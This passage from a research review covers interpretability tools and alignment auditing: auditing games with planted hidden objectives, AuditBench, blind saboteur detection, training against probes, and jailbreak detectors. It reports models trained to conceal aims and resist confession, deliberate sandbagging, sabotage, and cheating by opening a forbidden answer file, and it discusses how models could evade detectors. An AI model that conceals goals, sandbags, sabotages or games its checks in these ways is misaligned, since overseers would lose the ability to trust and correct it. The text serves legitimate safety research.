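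| Parts switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every part with any importance, nothing else | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Small differences in loss can matter because late in training even a slight improvement takes a lot of training, and it may include the rare abilities that an auditor cares about. The last column shows that with only the parts the method calls important, the model is no better than it was after about an eighth of its training. The only similar figure the researchers found is 10%, for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million features, though differences in training make the two hard to compare.

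A harsher test searches for the most damaging combination of settings for the supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the output had little to do with the original. In normal use every part is fully on, so no ordinary input produces these combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that requiring perfect resistance to the search would be too strict, since an optimiser can add up harmless noise from many unused parts. They don't know how much resistance is enough, so they can't yet say whether explanations of single sentences will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

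#### The princess's crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

This circuit is very readable, but it does better than the model it explains, which is a reason to doubt that the explanation is complete. Its six subcomponents score so well because the ones that favour other words are missing. When the optimiser could switch those back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such interference has 150 subcomponents, and its worst-case probability is still only 0.443. Many methods for finding circuits check only that the chosen parts are sufficient, and Bushnaq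 and colleagues think the results of those methods have the same fault.

Some of the parts clearly affect behaviour. Removing one of the four that carry gender changed the full model's top prediction to "his". But the researchers didn't try to understand all 150 parts, and their diagrams show how strongly one part influences another but not what function it computes. For the third prerequisite, knowing the operations, this work shows where to look but doesn't give a full account.

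Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed what it writes so that the model would finish every emoticon with a surprised "o". The edit worked without any training. A LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved the same goal with fewer side effects than the edit, while one trained on only ten had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose an easy case, but the LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because their training examples came from places where this subcomponent was important.

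### Scale and automation

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model, and about 6,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1, released in 2024. They want better ways to predict importance and find damaging combinations before scaling up. They also suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of data, which might take much less compute. This would suit an engineer with a known bug, but it would give up the broad coverage that an audit needs.

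Human work also limits the search. Software can propose thousands of structures, but for now people have to work out what most of them mean and test whether the model uses them. Software already labels features and subcomponents, but the rhyme curve shows that these labels can be misleading. In the decomposed model, the labels did not show that two subcomponents respond mainly to a token's position near the start of the text. Researchers traced the circuits for pronouns and brackets by hand, a few prompts at a time, and intend to automate this. Goodfire says it is developing specialised research agents to work out how models compute with the shapes it finds, but its post reports no results from them.

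## Auditing models for hidden objectives

An auditor who searches a model for hidden aims doesn't know whether it has any or what they are. To test how well such searches work, researchers run *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

### A model that flatters its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a model that learns these can score well with answers that people wouldn't prefer.

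In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how the original researchers planted this aim and repeat the process on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. Then they trained it to exploit all but five of these biases in its answers, and finally not to disclose that it did so. The model also exploited the remaining five, which it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

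Three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. It is hard to tell how much SAEs added to what a team could learn by reading the training data, because the SAE in that game was trained partly on the invented documents, which describe the biases in plain English. A real hidden objective would probably have no such documents, so an auditor could neither look up the answer nor use an SAE trained on text that states it.

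The replication is a fairer test of SAEs in this respect, because the researchers used one that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They had already tried two ways of questioning the new model, which had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original game but almost never worked this time. The researchers then ranked the SAE's features by their total activity at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, and also when it recommended a film or encouraged someone to vote. The only thing these habits share is that the documents describe them as biases of reward models, and the feature was active on those documents too.

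The find is impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and their prompts came from the data used to train the model to exploit the biases. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. The researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

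Anthropic has also replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, the agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic calls both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning. It had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too favourable.

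### Fourteen secrets in 56 models

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* has 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One makes the model subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another makes it cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The researchers trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and the other half on example conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

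The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each experiment, it can chat with the target model and use one extra tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

Three of the tools make the target model produce text in unusual ways. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in *text completion*, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool has a plain version and an assisted version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

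| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, plain | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or change activations did worse than the assisted questioning tools. The five were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens* (which translates a middle layer's activation directly into words) and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession, these tools together raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations.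 Where the training against confession was stronger, they lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points on average. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

There were exceptions. One group of models argues against AI regulation, but only when someone brings up specific legislation. In one version of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and text completion. For a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used activations helped, but assisted user sampling exposed the behaviour in nearly every run.

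Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead to the right answer. On the model that cheats at programming, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so these results are weaker evidence about what activations contain than about what a small model could do with them in 2026.

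The success of questioning depended on how the models were trained. Text completion worked best on the models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in one group, probably because it gets a model to produce more text like those documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

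### Planted flaws and natural ones

Whether an auditing tool finds a flaw depends heavily on how the flaw was trained into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation is about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool's success still varied widely across training methods, and the ranking of these methods changed with the quirk and the underlying model.

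One of their methods imitates how a quirk might arise by accident, by working it into the data for one of the model's normal training stages instead of adding a short course of training on it at the end. Activation oracles identified the quirk in about 11% of cases in these models, compared with 41% across all the trained models. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The tools worked best when the model could be compared with a version from before the quirk, but a flaw that developed gradually over months of training may have no obvious earlier version for comparison.

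Auditors may not be able to correct for this by assuming that realistic flaws are always harder to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a tool that reads activations recovered less information about a planted gender bias in clinical decisions from models that kept more of the original model's chat quality. Among models with a planted race bias, it recovered more from those that were more accurate at the clinical task. So there may be no single measure of realism that auditors can use to decide how far to discount a benchmark score.

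### Internal features in a pre-release assessment

Anthropic publishes a *system card* reporting the tests it ran before releasing each major model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influence which) as part of its alignment assessment, the search for harmful aims and habits.

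For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to these methods, reports that the company picked out the features that mattered for a given behaviour using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. The feature labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features can help explain a suspicious act that someone has already noticed, since they may show whether the model treated it as a routine step or as something to conceal. They are less helpful for showing that nothing suspicious happened elsewhere, and the labels may mislead, as they did for the rhyme curve.

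Anthropic's overall verdict on its models draws on more than internal features. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument, mainly for the later model Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The company considers it very unlikely that these models have undetected, severely harmful aims that affect their behaviour everywhere. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad aims, the way it trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely", provided they wouldn't all fail for the same cause. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

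By the time of this report, recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had already made Anthropic less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, refers back to the August report to explain why the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic kept the rating at low in the card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

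Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

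The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual conversations that incriminated the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The audit relied on what the models wrote and did, so its success is not evidence for or against reading activations.

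### What a clean result is worth

An auditor who finds a planted objective has shown that the method can work. To clear a model, we also need to know how often the method fails when there is something to find. Suppose that, before the audit, the probability that a model has a hidden objective is $p$. The audit detects such an objective with probability $s$, and for simplicity it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model has one anyway is

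$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If $p$, the probability before the audit that a model has a hidden objective, is 10% (an invented figure), a clean result lowers it to about 4.5% at the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, and only to 8% at the 22% average for the hardest group of models. Both results make the audit look more effective than it would be in practice, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses at it. In a real audit, nobody can tell the agent which guess was right, or that it should keep looking.

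Audits can also raise false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has no planted objective. The model affirmed that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal its motivations. An auditor who questioned only the suspect model could easily have taken this for a confession, so audits need harmless models for comparison, as in Anthropic's blind test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which auditors couldn't reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperform from ordinary ones, even with methods that used the models' internals.

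Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still find three out of three about one time in twenty ($0.37^3\approx 0.05$). To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 95%, auditors would have to find 59 planted objectives in a row.

Even 59 successes would only support a claim about objectives like the planted ones. Nobody has a representative sample of the hidden objectives that ordinary training might produce, and work on training methods shows that results don't carry over well even between two ways of planting the same quirk. More games can reveal weaknesses in an audit, but they can't establish how well it would work on objectives that weren't planted.

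The alternative is to explain enough of the model to leave little room for a hidden objective. Goodfire's promise of confident audits requires this, which makes the fourth prerequisite, knowing how much behaviour an account leaves out, especially important here. But the usual completeness scores are averages. If a model acts on a hidden aim in one conversation out of 10,000, an account that misses that conversation but covers all the others still explains 99.99% of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues' agent missed two of its three saboteurs in much the same way. An auditor would need a limit on the worst unexplained behaviour, and no method in these audits provides one.

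### What curves would have to add

None of these audits reported using curved geometry. SAE features and steering vectors are directions, and the logit lens compares an activation with one direction for each word. Activation oracles take whole activations as input and might in principle respond to a curve, but their output is text and doesn't describe any shapes.

In the replicated auditing game, a single direction was active across many of the biases, so it isn't obvious that a curve would have helped there. Geometry is more likely to help with behaviours that come in degrees. One hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* makes the model drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Summaries of the model's conversations described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for flattery and missed the behaviour. If cheerfulness lies on a curve, a tool that showed the model moving steadily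 along it might have made the pattern clearer. Grouping SAE features that belong to the same curve could also give the agent fewer fragments to sort through, which would address a difficulty the researchers observed.

Both ideas are easy to test, since the 56 models are public. Researchers could give the same agent a tool that groups features into curves and compare its success with what it achieves using ordinary SAE features or assisted questioning. They should also include models without planted behaviour, to see how often a new curve leads the agent to investigate a behaviour that doesn't exist.

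## Shaping training with internal features: rewards and data selection

Month answers and line breaks are easy to check. A training signal from inside the model would be more useful for qualities that are hard to check, such as whether a chatbot's biography of someone is true. Goodfire works on several such qualities under the name *intentional design*, so far mostly without using curves.

### Choosing what a model learns from an example

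In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath describes the programme using the example of a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to see both effects during training and keep only the improvement in maths.

Networks learn through *backpropagation*, which calculates how a small change to each number inside the network would affect its error. Goodfire combines this with an SAE to see which concepts an example would strengthen or weaken. For a feature with direction $d$ and strength $z_t$ at token $t$, it computes

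$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\,\big(d\cdot\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal L\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal L$ measures how the error changes with each entry of the activation $h_t$. A score far from zero means moving activations along that feature would change the error a lot. For the pirate text, the affected features included pirate speech, but also "transitional phrases beginning with So" and encouraging language, which have little to do with maths.

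According to McGrath, deleting the pirate direction from every update eventually fails. The model still makes errors on the pirate words, so later updates reduce those errors through some other direction. His principle of "not fighting backprop" is that developers should remove the reason to learn something rather than block one way of learning it.

### Adding a direction, or removing it

Two methods from 2025, both of which McGrath credits as influences, act on directions during fine-tuning. The first comes from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations for responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and for responses that don't. During fine-tuning, the researchers add a multiple of this vector $v$ to the activations:

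$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Adding a sycophancy vector during training makes a model more sycophantic while it trains, but is meant to keep it from learning the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, training doesn't have to move the model in that direction to fit the data. The researchers stop adding the vector after training, which should remove the sycophancy it caused.

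*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, does the opposite. It deletes the unwanted directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model has to fit the data without them:

$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the unwanted concepts.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on many datasets and measured how far each model moved along a trait's vector. This distance correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Vectors for other traits also gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors are only partly specific. Casademunt and colleagues worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method, CAFT, reduced these answers about tenfold, and they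 report that it did not make the model worse at the task it was trained on.

The two sets of numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the equations suggest when each method should work. Adding a vector makes sense if the training data contain the trait, because fitting the data then requires the trait and the vector can supply it. Deleting a direction makes sense if the model can fit the data without it, as it probably can with insecure code, which doesn't require general malice. Otherwise, the model may just use another direction for the same concept.

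### Turning a probe's reading into a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

The researchers first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, to pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and label each as supported or not. They then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these labels. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. On held-out examples, the second probe gave a false claim a higher score than a true one 94% of the time.

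When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim and to write the new text. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or a correction succeeds. To succeed, a correction has to identify the mistake and replace it with something true. The reward for a piece of new text $y$ is

$$r(y)=\ell(y)\,s(y)\,p\big(h_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

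where $\ell$ scores how readable the text is, $s$ scores whether it is on topic, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of success. The original Gemma supplies the first two scores in words. Because the three are multiplied, a correction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns only 0.09 if its readability is 0.1. Reinforcement learning then makes text with high rewards more likely.

The term $h_{\text{base}}$ matters most for the argument about detectors. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text that the model in training has written, and the probe reads the frozen copy's activations. The model in training can therefore change those activations, and so raise its reward, only by writing different text.

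Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything with web search.

#### Where the 58% comes from

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but it has to run all four probes while the model is in use, with 32 candidate rewrites for each flagged claim. The trained model alone hallucinated only 10% less. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for another 13 percentage points. The remaining 35 came from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which made false claims less common in the rest of the text.

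Much of this reduction doesn't depend on the training. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same monitoring probes and inserted its own untrained corrections, the total reduction was comparable to the trained model's 31% with its corrections kept out of the text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that the untrained model gets a 24.9% reduction just from seeing corrections in its own answer. So detecting errors and pointing them out could produce roughly half of the headline figure without the training.

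A test without any training provides a better argument for using internals. The researchers drew 256 candidate rewrites per hallucination from the original Gemma and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written scores from 1 to 10. Choosing with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about which corrections are good that its written scores don't capture.

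There were few visible side effects. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The benchmarks may not have been very sensitive, since the original Gemma scored 23.3% in the same set-up on a set of maths problems where Google had reported 83.8%. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so it didn't simply say less. In rare cases, repeated corrections made an answer degenerate.

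Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If Gemini tended to miss some kind of falsehood, the probes would learn to miss it too, and the final score wouldn't reflect it. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to limit this problem.

### Reading a dataset before training on it

In preference training, developers show a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and make the preferred one more likely. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses no information about why one response is better. If raters like both correct answers and emojis, the model learns to produce both.

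In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such lessons. Their main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. As Ai2 (2026) points out, this kind of tracing depends on access to the individual responses and the intermediate versions of a model, which most companies keep private.

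The researchers ran both responses in each pair through an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped features that tend to fire together, and sorted the pairs into clusters with similar content. For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ measure how much more the features appear in the preferred response than in the rejected one. For a cluster $B_k$ they computed

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb E_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb E_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

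If preferred responses are longer, they activate more features everywhere, and subtracting the second average removes this effect. If $\Delta$ is strongly negative for refusal features among requests for dangerous information, the raters' choices there favour complying, so training will probably make the model refuse less.

After training, the researchers compared the features in the model's new answers with those in its old ones. Forecasts made by starting from a feature group and scanning the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the changes. Forecasts about a particular kind of prompt explained 58%. The second type is harder because a cluster of prompts often contains about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Both the forecasts and the measured outcomes use the same SAE features and prompts from the same dataset, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the method forecasts behaviour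 that the SAE misses.

The specific findings are more persuasive than the correlation. Training on Dolci raised general benchmark scores but made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces part of this to preference pairs in which the request is framed as fiction and the preferred response complies. Another cluster of pairs rewarded flattering people who proposed nonsensical theories of physics. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed after training, so a developer relying on them would have missed this. One cluster rewarded stories about characters passing gas in a pond and killing the fish, which nobody would have written a test for.

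This is progress on the first prerequisite, finding structures without being told what to look for. It goes further than the stray `@@` in Haiku because the researchers didn't create the fault. But a person still had to look through the clusters, with help from labels written by GPT-5-mini, and decide which ones were a problem.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, also try to predict unwanted behaviour before training. They average a model's activations over a candidate dataset, inject the average into the model before training it, and look for biases in its output. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts instead from a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 7B has already learned. It uses probes to find the training examples responsible and reports that retraining without them significantly reduces the behaviour.

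### Changing the lesson

Preference training with a reward $r$ has a known ideal solution. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, the trained model's probability is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the original. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and raters' fondness for emojis adds 0.7 to the reward. Training then roughly doubles the odds of an answer with emojis over an equally good one without, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. Subtracting 0.7 from the reward of every answer with emojis removes the effect. Bhalla and colleagues call this *reward shaping*, and use a probe or SAE feature to measure how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept.

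They compared it with three alternatives. *Data filtering* removes the examples or tokens that teach the concept. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt, so the model associates the trait with the request. *Activation steering* adds a direction, much like a persona vector, to the model's activations during training.

As a check, they rewrote responses to 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions, and all four methods greatly reduced that rate. But a planted fault with distinctive words is easy to target, and results were mixed on faults already in the data.

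| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| One kind of formatting (bold, emojis, tables, dashes or horizontal lines) | Reward shaping and token filtering worked best, but most versions also changed the other kinds |
| Willingness to comply with harmful requests | Reward shaping increased refusals most consistently, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Partly reduced |
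| Physics flattery, pond stories, recognising benchmark questions | Lower on average, but not by a statistically significant amount |

Formatting is a useful test case because a text search can count it exactly. Linear probes trained to detect bold text, for example, seem to have detected decorated text in general, so acting on them changed everything decorative. Acting on SAE features was more specific but removed less of the targeted formatting. The fifth prerequisite is changing one thing without side effects, and these methods don't yet meet it even for bold text.

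Deleting examples of a behavior may also fail to stop training from strengthening it. The researchers deleted the pond stories they could find with a text search, but training still made the model somewhat more willing to write them. An earlier stage of training had contained many more of these stories. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other fan fiction in the preference data strengthened the habit because the model had learned the two together.

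### Learning to satisfy the detector

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a February 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies an old objection about training on internal signals to Goodfire. If developers penalise whatever a detector picks up, the model can lower the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses. In the second case, the problem remains and the developers can no longer see it. One commenter argued that choosing among the parts of an update helps only if developers understand all of them, since otherwise the training pressure shifts to the parts they don't understand.

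The same concern applies to data selection. Suppose 1,000 examples in a dataset teach deception and a detector flags 900 of them. If we delete those 900, a second search with the same detector finds nothing, even though 100 remain. The deletion improves the dataset, but the second search provides very little evidence that no such examples are left.

McGrath accepts that naive versions of training against a probe fail in this way, but replies that simple changes, such as running the probe on the frozen copy, have worked so far. The evidence from the hallucination work is encouraging. After training, the reward probes selected corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, so training hadn't made the activations unreadable to the probes. Gemini, whose judgments weren't used directly as rewards, also found fewer false claims.

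But a frozen copy prevents only one way of gaming the reward. The model in training could still learn to write false corrections that look true to the original Gemma. That didn't happen much in 360 steps of training on hallucinations, but Prasad and colleagues say it might with more steps. It would be a mistake to assume the result holds for deception, where a behaviour may succeed because nobody notices it.

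Two other studies report failures. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. They attribute the collapse to the design of the reinforcement learning, which fits McGrath's view that details matter. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a milder failure in a simulated robot. Choosing actions by their SAE features produced a much higher internal reward than choosing at random, but did not make the robot more successful.

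Bhalla and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they steered preferred responses to strengthen refusals, the trained model became less responsive to the refusal direction. This loss was smaller but still present when they recalculated the direction from the trained model. Steering the rejected responses worked better. Their explanation, which is close to the one McGrath would give, is that steering the preferred responses pushed against what the data taught, while steering the rejected responses accounted for it.

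A later Goodfire paper comes closer to the case that worries critics because it penalises a bad behaviour, whereas the hallucination work rewarded good corrections. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes models that were given maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training led them to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe during training sharply reduces such cheating in models about 1/300th the size of the largest. Showing that the cheating has stopped would require checking for it with a method not used in training.

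McGrath proposes something like this as a general rule, using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, for training and tools that need more, such as activation oracles, for the final test. He notes that tools that share assumptions may also miss the same problems. The tools he would reserve for the final test are also not very strong yet. In *AuditBench*, activation oracles did worse than questioning the model with varied prompts.

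### Whether these methods need curves

Persona vectors, CAFT and most of the methods for changing what a dataset teaches work with straight directions. The hallucination probes are more flexible, because they combine activations from several tokens, but they aren't designed to find curves. The dataset forecasts come closest to neural geometry, because their grouping of SAE features follows the earlier work on reassembling curves. But they use the groups as rough topics and don't depend on the groups' shape.

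McGrath writes that networks have "significant manifold structure" that researchers can't yet exploit without substantial effort. The show notes for *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him and his colleague Dan Balsam, describe a shift at Goodfire from SAEs towards geometric structure. So the company expects geometry to matter for intentional design, but has produced its results so far without it.

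It isn't clear that fixing these failures requires curves either. Bold text and tables are both kinds of formatting, which is part of an assistant's style. Physics flattery combines a subject with a way of responding. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that training methods need to represent how concepts are related, so that a developer could discourage tables without affecting other formatting. A hierarchy of straight directions might be enough for that.

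Traits that come in degrees are a better test of whether rewards should follow a curve. One experiment used reward shaping to make a model more playful. Playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the shaping, while general benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion. The drop may only reflect a trade-off between playfulness and correctness. But if degrees of playfulness lie on a curve, rewarding movement along a straight line could also change other things, just as steering Llama in a straight line widened its bell curve when the aim was to move the mean. Training two models to be equally playful, one with a reward based on a fitted curve and the other with a reward based on a straight direction, would show whether the curve preserves more of the model's other abilities.

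## Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding, and the replies

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues now argue that researchers can do useful safety work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. If they are right, engineers have less reason to wait for full understanding, even if Goodfire is right about what it would allow.

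### A task where simple probes beat SAEs

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so the researchers looked for a practical task where SAEs ought to help. They chose to detect prompts from users who want help with something harmful, including prompts disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the result in March 2025.

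They trained detectors on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

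The opposite happened. On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Detectors using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, while those using about 20 did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE also seems to discard relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

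SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, a benefit these scores don't reflect. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so an SAE feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. The researchers corrected the data, which also stopped the linear probe from learning this shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could detect such flaws about as well.

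Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAEs performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAE might have missed some of the concepts that matter. They made SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The cases so far fit this claim. Researchers with thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent don't need an SAE to look for it, but there were no labels for the pond stories in Dolci's preference data. DeepMind's result therefore gives little evidence about the first prerequisite, finding structures without being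 told what to look for.

### The pragmatic vision

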